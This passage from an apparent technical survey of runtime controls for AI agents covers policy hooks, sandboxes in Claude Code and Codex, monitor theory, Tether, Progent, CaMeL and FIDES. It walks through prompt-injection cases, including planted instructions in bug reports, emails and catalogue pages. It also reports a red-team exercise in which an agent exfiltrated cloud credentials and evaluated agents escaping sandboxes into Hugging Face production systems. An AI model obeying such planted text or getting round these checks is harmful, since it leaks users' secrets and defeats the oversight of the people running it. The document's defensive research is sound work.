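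Fogel (2026) describes the mechanism in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, written for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the standard. Before an action, the host runs a hook that sends the tool, its arguments, the identity involved and the earlier turns to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. The guardian can permit, refuse or change the action, ask about it, or defer it. The hooks cover the start and end of a session, user messages, tool calls, reading and writing memory, retrieving documents, starting a subagent, and responses. The launch announcement, *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* (01net), adds hooks for running code and for the move from planning to execution, but lists only three decisions: allow, deny or modify.

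The hooks for memory and subordinate agents are useful additions to Microsoft's list of interception points. Checking what the agent writes to memory could stop a planted preference before it does harm in later sessions.

Separating the guardian keeps the rules out of the host's code, so a security team can maintain one set for many agents. But the guardian still depends on the host to run the hook, describe the action accurately and wait for the answer. A guardian built on a language model would also share some of the weaknesses of the model it supervises.

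Implementers can start with a small mandatory core and add layers such as activity tracing or a live inventory of the agent's components. According to a roadmap in a copy of the project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, a later version will add support for refusing and changing actions in the Model Context Protocol itself and in a similar protocol for communication between agents.

### Sandboxes as a second limit

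All these checks take place before an action. A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs. It can stop a command that the checks permitted from reading login keys or contacting an unknown server, but it would not have stopped the email to the partner, since the agent needed the mail service for its legitimate task.

A sandbox for this purpose must restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, and that one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

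Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number grew. Because asking users had stopped working well, Anthropic added a sandbox, which reduced the number of requests by 84%. That figure measures convenience, and perhaps attention, but not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

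According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. A sandboxed command can write to the project's directory and a temporary one, but by default it can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials. The command's network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, whose list of permitted domains starts empty.

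OpenAI's Codex has stricter default settings. *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex on a user's computer normally runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and can write only to the current workspace. If the user turns on network access without turning on a separate proxy, commands can connect anywhere. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and stored secrets to install software. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline by default.

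Both products rely on the operating system for enforcement, using Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux. Both also protect some of their own configuration files inside the project, because a command that could edit those files might loosen the rules for later commands.

Both products also let some commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code can retry a failed command there, usually after the user or a classifier approves, and administrators can turn this off. Codex requests approval before it leaves the sandbox, and a second agent can review some of these requests in the user's place. OpenAI (2026) reports that the company makes the sandbox compulsory for its own employees and sets rules they cannot override, but still lets certain common commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval.

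Any person or process that can grant an exception to the sandbox is part of the security boundary. Anthropic points out that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get Claude Code's outer process to run a command without the sandbox. For Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic first put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and let no outside process grant exceptions. Any failure when the virtual machine started then made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. The isolation also prevented companies' own security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine.

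An internal exercise in February 2026 shows the value of limits that apply regardless of intent. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send out cloud credentials, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check that compared the action with the user's request would have found little wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the theft.

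Sandboxes fail too. *Agent harness engineering* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) describes how agents under evaluation escaped theirs in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### How much time interception takes

The delays given in the AARM paper are estimates rather than measurements. Errico expects checking a fixed rule to take less than a millisecond, and numerically comparing an action with the user's request to add tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

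Other measurements also show that checking fixed rules takes little time. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, averaged 0.198 milliseconds per decision, though the test was so small that the 95th percentile and the slowest case were the same. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports a few microseconds for a checker running beside the agent. Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, so a system that issues one for every action would spend far longer on credentials than on rules.

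Intercepting and recording an action also takes time. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that keeps track of the session, these steps added about 15 to 45 milliseconds, while the fixed rules took less than one. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) measured a median of 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated runs, of which rule evaluation took 6.8. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcement in the kernel made agent tasks take 1.9% longer. The overhead reached 8.4% when the machine was compiling a kernel, a much heavier load on the operating system.

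Delays become noticeable when a check uses another language model. *Parallax* (2026) reports a median of about 2.1 seconds for such a check. *SARC* (2026) rejects the approach, arguing that it doubles the time per step and is as unpredictable as the model it should restrain. However, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) added only about 42% to the time per step, taking 1.57 seconds to review each step when the agent itself took 3.75 seconds. Another guard model in the same test, LlamaGuard-3-8B, took only 0.15 seconds but gave no reason for its verdict. The objection about unpredictability applies to both guard models.

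Refusals can delay an agent more than any of these overheads. In *Sapien*'s tests, each blocked action made the agent run its model again, which took between 4.4 and 10.7 seconds on average, depending on the benchmark and the model. A fast rule that often refuses legitimate actions could therefore delay an agent more than a slower, more accurate one. These studies used different agents, tasks and machines, so their figures can't be used to rank AARM's four architectures by speed.

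### Matching the architecture to the control available

For most organisations, the choice will depend more on which parts of the system they can access than on the delay each check adds. Errico recommends checking at several layers where possible. A company that runs its own agents might use code inside the host as the main check, a gateway for tools that use the protocol, and kernel rules for fixed prohibitions. One policy engine can serve all three, which keeps the rules consistent. A company that only rents a hosted agent has far fewer options, but it can still check any calls the agent makes to the company's own services as they arrive.

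| What the organisation controls | Suitable enforcement point | Useful addition | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, network and machine | Code inside the host, or a gateway if the tools use the protocol | Kernel rules for fixed prohibitions, and a sandbox | Harmful actions that look legitimate in context and break no fixed rule |
| Code and network, but not the machine | Code inside the host or a gateway | Both together | Actions of scripts and other programs below the tool layer |
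| Network only | Gateway | The user's request, passed on at the start of the session | Files and shell commands on the agent's machine |
| Its own rules only, with vendor hooks | Vendor hooks | Checks at the organisation's own tools | Any tools that the vendor left without a hook |
| Its own rules only, without vendor hooks | Checks at the organisation's own tools | A contract that requires the vendor to add hooks | Everything the agent does with other tools |

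## Writing the rules an action must satisfy

An enforcement point can hold a tool call, but someone has to write the rules that determine what happens to it, and rules about access alone are not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a manufacturer's stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. An instruction on a vendor's catalogue page causes the agent to place forty bad orders. An access policy would allow all of them, because the agent's identity is valid, its role permits ordering, it has clearance for the data it reads, and it acts within business hours. Stopping the orders would require a rule that checks the order itself and what led up to it.

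### Defining an action and a policy

Errico defines an action as a list of six things:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

Here t is the tool, op the operation, p the parameters, id the identity behind the request, ctx the session context and ts the time. In AARM's sample record for the email to the outside partner, the tool is email, the operation is "send", the parameters are the address, subject and body, and the identity includes both Alice and the agent. The context contains Alice's request for a sales summary, the earlier query of the customer table, and two labels for the data read so far, "confidential" and "PII" (personally identifiable information).

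A policy is a function from an action and the session context C to one of five decisions:

π: (a, C) → {allow, deny, modify, step up, defer}

"Step up" means pausing for a person's approval, and "defer" means holding the action until more information is available. Each policy has a condition that determines when it applies, a decision, and a priority number that settles conflicts with other policies. A policy that modifies actions also needs a function that makes the change, for example by removing a recipient.

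The context grows as the agent works. After action n, the system adds the action, its output o and any signals δ derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

The same tool call can therefore get different decisions at different moments in one session, which Anderson's table of permissions could not represent. Errico does not prescribe a language for the rules. Existing policy engines such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar will work, as long as they evaluate the context along with the action.

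### AARM's four special classes

For many actions a fixed rule gives the answer and nothing in the context changes it. Errico defines four special classes for the others.

| Class | Decision before considering context | Context | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | Ignored | Deny |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Conflicts with the user's request | Deny |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | Clearly fits the user's request | Allow, or ask a person |
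| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | Missing, ambiguous or contradictory | Hold the action |

Deleting the production database is forbidden. If the user asked for a quarterly report, a context-dependent deny stops the agent from opening personnel records, even though it has permission to read them. If the user asked the agent to clear out yesterday's test data, a context-dependent allow lets it delete those records.

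Errico's example for the last class is an agent that starts replacing a credential outside the usual maintenance window, after an ambiguous request. AARM requires the system to defer when a rule depends on context that has no value yet, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. If the system computes a confidence score, it must also defer when the score falls below a threshold the organisation has set.

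A mistaken context-dependent deny blocks legitimate work, whereas a mistaken context-dependent allow permits something the organisation had decided to refuse, based on a context that includes tool outputs an attacker may have written. It seems sensible to require much better evidence for context-dependent allows and, for destructive actions, to prefer asking a person over allowing the action directly.

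### Customer data and an outside email

In the version of the sales task that goes wrong, the agent first asks to query the customer table. Alice has permission to read customer records, so the policy engine allows the query. The system then adds the query and its result to the session context, along with the label "PII".

AARM allows that label to come from a tag attached to the data source, from pattern matching (for instance on the format of a phone number), or from a rule that assigns a sensitivity to everything a certain tool returns. If none of these provides a label, the system must treat the data as having the highest sensitivity the organisation uses.

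Next the agent requests the email. It has permission to use the email tool, and Alice may write to partners, so a check of the email alone would allow it. But the following rule, simplified from Errico, also applies:

```
Rule:      no outside email after personal data
Applies:   the tool is email
           AND the recipient is outside the company
           AND this session has read data labelled PII
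Decision:  deny
Priority:  100
```

All three conditions hold, so the engine refuses the email and records the reason. If the agent had written to the leadership team, the second condition would have failed and the email would have gone out. AARM's rule against deleting a database has priority 1,000.

The email rule is both too strict and too narrow. Once the agent has read one customer record, it can't send any outside email for the rest of the session, even to book a restaurant. Labels that follow individual pieces of data can make such a rule more precise. The rule also covers only the email tool, so the agent could still send the same data through a chat message or a file upload unless those have rules too.

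Microsoft publishes a similar example for an email agent that must not write to outside recipients. Its specification separates the rule from the manifest, a file that tells the host when to apply the rule and to what. In simplified form, the manifest contains:

```
Policy:              email_policy, written in Rego
Interception point:  before a tool call
Examine:             the arguments of the call
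Tool:                send_email, clearance "internal"
```

The rule is in a separate file written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. It denies the call if the recipient's address is external. In Microsoft's demonstration, a Python host and a Node host load the same manifest, submit the same call and get the same refusal.

This rule doesn't depend on what the agent has read. To reproduce AARM's rule, the host would have to include the sensitivity of earlier data in the snapshot it sends, and the Rego file would have to test for it. Microsoft's rule is better for an agent that only needs to write to colleagues, because it requires no labels or history, but an agent that answers customers' emails couldn't work under it.

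### Forbidding actions or permitting them

A system can use a list of forbidden actions, such as emailing outsiders, and allow everything else, or use a list of permitted actions and refuse everything else.

The *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (2026), an open specification for running agents, argues for specifying what is permitted. It gives each tool a contract that declares which parameters the tool accepts and their types, so that the agent has no valid way to request a dangerous action. For example, an email tool could accept only a choice from a fixed set of recipient groups. The agent would then be unable to enter a partner's address, so nobody would need to write a rule about partners.

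Hardy raised much the same objection to protecting Tymshare's billing file by name. Whoever writes a forbidden list has to think of every harmful action, including ones that become possible when a developer adds a tool. People usually discover an omission from a permitted list when someone complains that the agent can't do its job, but they may discover one from a forbidden list through an incident.

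The project's tests support this more strongly for the shape of an action than for its content. Across 874 adversarial runs with hosted models, its software refused all 263 forbidden tool calls the models attempted. In four kinds of attack that depended only on the action, none of 560 attempts escaped, compared with 88–98% on ordinary Python setups, including ones isolated in Docker containers. Attacks hidden in the text of a permitted parameter succeeded more often. With every text filter switched on, GPT-5 still got about 16% of them through, while six of the seven other models tested got 1–4% through. Stronger models have come out since, and these results give little reason to expect filters to work better against them.

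Writing a permitted list also requires knowing what the task needs, which is the difficulty Booth and colleagues raised about least privilege. In practice the two kinds of list work well together. An organisation can permit a narrow set of tools and parameters, and add a few prohibitions that still apply if someone later makes the permitted list too broad.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements can't be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however well they are written. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits for mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism's decisions can depend only on what the system has done so far, not on what it will do next or might have done instead.

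Schneider treats each run of a system as a sequence of steps, and derives three conditions that an enforceable policy must meet:

1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If a partial run τ violates the policy, then every continuation τσ violates it too. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. If a run σ violates the policy, then some finite beginning of σ already does, so the monitor can detect the violation at a definite step.

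Policies that meet all three are what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which he models as a machine with two states. The machine starts in the state "no file read" and permits everything. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", where it permits every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the machine has no transition for that step, so the monitor stops the program. AARM's email rule has the same structure, with "read data labelled PII" in place of reading a file. Schneider warns that such a policy works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

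The first condition rules out an exact policy on information flow. An email reveals customer data if its text would have been different had the data been different, and a monitor cannot check this because it sees only the run that took place. It can only enforce a stricter policy that guarantees there is no leak. AARM's rule does this by refusing all outside email after the agent reads personal data. The restaurant booking was therefore blocked partly because of this limit on monitoring and partly because the rule is crude.

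The other two conditions rule out guarantees that something will eventually happen. Schneider's monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller provide the service. Similarly, a rule can keep the sales report away from the wrong people but can't ensure that its intended recipients get it. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class.

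Schneider's result implies that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies, so an organisation can put some rules in a gateway and others in the kernel. He assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the monitored program can't tamper with the monitor, which are two of Anderson's three requirements.

### Two agents and one budget

A monitor must also observe every step its rule covers. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sees only its own part of the system, where its purchase is within the limit. If both buy at the same time, they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew.

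AARM's session context doesn't prevent this by itself, because it records only one session and the two agents may be working in different ones. In Schneider's terms, "total spending never exceeds $100,000" is a safety property of the two agents combined, so one monitor must receive both agents' purchases to enforce it. The monitor also has to decide on each purchase and record any spending before it considers the next. Otherwise it could approve both purchases against the same starting balance.

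Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, lets agents propose changes but not make them. A "meta-agent" with access to the whole state checks each proposal against a list of invariants, which are statements that must always be true, and applies the change only if all of them would still hold. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by running a fixed checklist. Sterling contrasts this with the common practice of asking a language model whether a change is acceptable and following its answer.

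Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even as a result of prompt injection, and that the log contains every decision. The proofs don't protect against an invariant that misstates the policy, and a person in charge can still commit a change that breaks an invariant. Sterling also recommends surrounding each agent with ordinary runtime checks, because real software has bugs that the proofs don't account for.

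### Tether and machine-checked rules

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves more about rules, for agents that run commands in a terminal. In its example, a company has a sensitive inventory file and a harmless status report. The agent uploads the report to an outside site, overwrites the report with the inventory, and then uploads the report again. A good monitor must allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the commands are identical.

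Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network request at a proxy. It traces the command's system calls and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy engine allows these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the request. Otherwise, it discards both. Tracing and translating the system calls recovers some of the meaning that an ordinary kernel monitor lacks, and it works for commands inside a script.

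The engine keeps a state with three parts: the sensitivity of what the agent has read, the agent's privilege level, and a label for each file or network address. Copying the inventory changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". A simplified version of the upload rule is:

```
On upload(source, destination):
    if label(source) ≤ Public then allow, else deny
```

The first upload passes and the second fails, and the result would be the same if the data had gone through several temporary files on the way.

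The rules are written in Lean, a programming language with a small program that checks mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that, for every policy in their language, adding a permissive rule can never override a refusal, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the engine's state unchanged. They also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that the agent can't gain extra privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The invariants hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length. The team used a language model to help write the proofs, which is safe because Lean's checker rejects faulty ones.

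To test the policy in practice, the team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents did ordinary work, sometimes alongside a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature that uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to review actions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
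| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The team based Tether's perfect score only on runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, so the selection favored it. The team estimates that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content, such as whether a file that the agent may edit contains malicious code. Tether can't make those judgments. It also can't follow data through databases or background processes, though it can refuse to let the agent use them. The team refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. On the larger benchmark, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

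In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent made edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which an organisation might well want to stop. Tether blocked another 17 because of commands such as a search across the whole disk, which opens secret files. It can't determine from system calls alone whether the agent uses what is in them.

The proofs apply only after Tether has translated system calls into abstract actions. If the translation misses a copy, the engine's conclusions are correct for the recorded sequence of events but not for what actually happened. When the team had a model attack the system, 40% of attacks succeeded against the first version because of gaps in the tracing. None succeeded after two rounds of repairs. The guarantee also assumes that the operating-system kernel, file isolation, network proxy and Lean software work correctly. Within those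 limits, it is much stronger than any guarantee a language model's review can give. Anderson would probably have considered the policy engine small enough to analyse, though not everything beneath it.

### Measuring drift from the request

None of these rules detects an agent that stays within its permissions and wanders away from its task. Errico's semantic distance is meant for such cases, though AARM only recommends it. A learned model converts the user's original request r₀ and the current action aₙ into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The system then computes:

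d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The distance is 0 if they match exactly and about 1 if they have nothing in common. In the sample record for the email to the partner, the distance is 0.72. Errico also recommends tracking drift over the whole session, for example with a moving average, so that many small departures add up. When the value passes a threshold, the system can raise an alert, hold the action or ask a person.

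An action's similarity to the request doesn't show that the user authorised it. Emailing the sales summary to the leadership team and emailing it to a competitor differ by one address, so both would probably score as similar to the request. Looking up the team's addresses in a staff directory is a necessary step, but it has little in common with a request about sales and might score lower than either email.

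The number also needs to be calibrated before it is useful. Errico sets no universal threshold and tells organisations to test the embedding model on action sequences known to be harmless or malicious. Most of the alarms from even a well-calibrated check will be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand is hostile, and a monitor catches every hostile run and wrongly blocks 4.7% of the rest, as Tether did. It would then block about 47 harmless runs for each hostile one. Sistla and colleagues make the same general point about base rates.

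Using an embedding model or a language-model judge also means relying on the kind of model that runtime assurance was supposed to avoid relying on. Auto Mode, for instance, sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

There is still a good case for using a model as a judge. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes fixed rules as fast, cheap, auditable and precise on the threats they were written for, but argues that refining them cannot remove their structural limits. For example, a fixed rule will miss malicious code in a permitted file, which a capable model may notice. A judge that catches half of such cases is better than none, provided the system doesn't depend on it for anything else.

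Schneider's analysis suggests that ruling out additional runs can never break a safety property, so a judge that can only refuse or hold actions leaves the guarantees of the fixed rules intact. Its mistakes delay or block legitimate work. If a judge can also approve actions the rules would otherwise forbid, its mistakes can let forbidden actions through. Semantic distance therefore fits AARM's context-dependent deny and defer classes reasonably well, but is poor grounds for a context-dependent allow.

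### Letting a model write the rules

Someone has to write all these rules, and a list of permitted actions that fits one task will be wrong for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules and limits what the model can do in that role.

In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a policy based only on the user's request, which permits only a search for that email. Progent blocks any call the policy doesn't permit. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also permitting the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Later it learns the user's Slack name and proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward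 the whole inbox to an outsider.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent adopts it automatically. Restricting the Slack recipient passes this test, but adding the Slack tool requires approval, as would adding an email tool in response to the planted instruction. Even if the model is completely fooled, it can't extend the agent's permissions without approval. ActPlane similarly protects its original rules when it lets an agent add new ones.

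Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Many of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

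The tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these headline figures are not evidence for the solver. Most of the benefit came from the initial policy, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% with updates switched off. Refusing all expansions gave a slightly lower rate than approving them all, and having a person review the initial policy and each expansion brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

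Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and reasonably clear. The solver compares each policy with the previous one, not with the task. If a vague request leads the model to initially permit email to anyone, later updates can keep that permission without approval. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

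Tether also used a language model to draft its policy and revise it until it satisfied the seven invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. Sterling has a human expert describe the field of work in a formal vocabulary, then has a model derive the agents' roles and the invariants from that description. It cites research in which models were worse than people at creating such descriptions but good at reasoning from existing ones. In both methods, a person is responsible for deciding what the rules should achieve, and neither method can check that decision. For example, if the expert enters a budget of $1,000,000 where the company meant $100,000, the system will enforce the $1,000,000 limit.

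## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions or leaking secrets

AARM's rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data also blocks an email to book a restaurant, because the rule doesn't check whether the email contains customer data. That is hard to check once the data has passed through the model. After reading two hundred customer records, an agent can write that the firm's biggest client in the north is unhappy with its contract without repeating a phrase from the records. Errico lists tracing data through a model's context window, the text it can draw on at one time, as an open problem.

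An agent can also read a planted instruction in a document and make a tool call that helps carry it out without repeating any of its words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content. A check that examines one call at a time has no record of that influence.

### Labels and how they combine

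Information-flow control does not examine the text. The system labels each piece of data by its source when the data arrives, and gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict. Denning worked out the mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written the data: trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records whether the data is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the system combines two pieces of data, the stricter label wins on each count:

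(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

So if the model writes a paragraph from a trusted, secret report and an untrusted, public web page, the paragraph is both untrusted and secret. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and then only people on both lists may read the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so the standard rule gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. This avoids Errico's problem without solving it, because the system assumes the customer data went everywhere it could have instead of tracing where it went.

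Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for checking the labels when the agent calls a tool. The first allows an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, since a hijacked agent could send secrets only to people already entitled to them.

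### A bug report with a planted instruction

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. It can read reports, read and write project files, and post public comments. One report looks ordinary but ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply. The worst case for the labels is a model that believes the instruction:

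| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the whole context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to sort the report | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None needed |
| The agent reads the report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| The agent reads the file of secrets | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allow |
| The agent tries to post a comment | None | Untrusted, private | Refuse, because the tool accepts only public data |
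| The agent tries to overwrite a project file | None | Untrusted, private | Refuse, because the tool does not accept untrusted data |

The refusals would be the same if the model had translated the secret into French, or if the comment said only "thank you for the report", because the label applies to the whole context. Once this agent has read the secrets, it can't post anything in that session without an exception. The obvious way to avoid this is to keep the untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

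### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), does this by splitting the agent between two models. The idea comes from the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an agent that has to tell Bob about a meeting, when Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

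First, a "privileged" model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = ask_quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the messages in a variable that the privileged model never reads. On the second line, it passes them to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return a value of the expected type, here an email address.

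The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries these records over to anything computed from the value. Before each tool call, it passes the call, its arguments and their records to a policy function, which allows or denies the call.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the channel's history to an outsider. Even if this misleads the quarantined model, the program has no line that forwards anything. The quarantined model can still return the attacker's address as Bob's. Separating the models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the policies. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message to the attacker. It would also stop the message when there is no attack, because Bob's address always comes from the channel.

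This conflict is visible when CaMeL runs with and without its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, did both on the banking tasks of AgentDojo:

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

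Separating the models stopped nearly all the attacks here, and the policies stopped the last few while roughly halving the number of completed tasks. Separation worked this well partly because, in about two thirds of the benchmark's pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan. The sample is small (sixteen tasks, three runs each), with margins of error above 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. However, they cite a separate test on workplace-chat tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

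Both settings in that table include the separation, so neither shows how an undefended agent would perform. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. With no policies switched on, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, presumably because stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't read. Any loss from the policies would add to these figures.

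### FIDES: hiding only what needs hiding

Costa and colleagues' own design, FIDES, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. The model may read any field whose label is no stricter than the conversation's. FIDES stores the other fields in variables and gives the model only the variable names, so the conversation keeps its label. In a list of emails, for example, the model might read the time each email arrived but not its subject or text.

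The model can pass a hidden variable to a tool by name, or have an isolated model without tools answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable. The model can also inspect the variable directly, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policies may refuse later calls.

One of the paper's examples is a request to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. CaMeL could write this as a program with two branches. FIDES fetches the emails, hides their text from the planning model, and uses the isolated model to check whether they contain such a request, accepting only yes or no as output. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

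Strictly speaking, the yes or no is untrusted too. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of a value to its label, ordered by how much information it can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. The attacker can still cause an unnecessary meeting, but anyone can already do that by requesting one.

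Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The second column shows how many tasks require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, and the fourth gives results for an agent with the same policies but nothing hidden.

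| Area | Steps depend on the data | No defence | Policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, completion fell from 84% with no defence to 42% with policies alone, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES didn't help with travel tasks. The policies already let most travel tools run on untrusted data as long as no secret leaves, so hiding the data gained nothing, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the agent with policies alone doubled to 16 points. Costa and colleagues call the loss against unprotected systems modest, which is fair for o1 with the policies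 off, where the gap was 6.3%, but hardly fair for GPT-4o with them on, where it was 34 points.

The zero was also measured with labels that were correct by construction, because the team treated a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test shows that enforcement works when the labels are correct, but an organisation labelling its own mailboxes and databases can't assume its labels will be correct.

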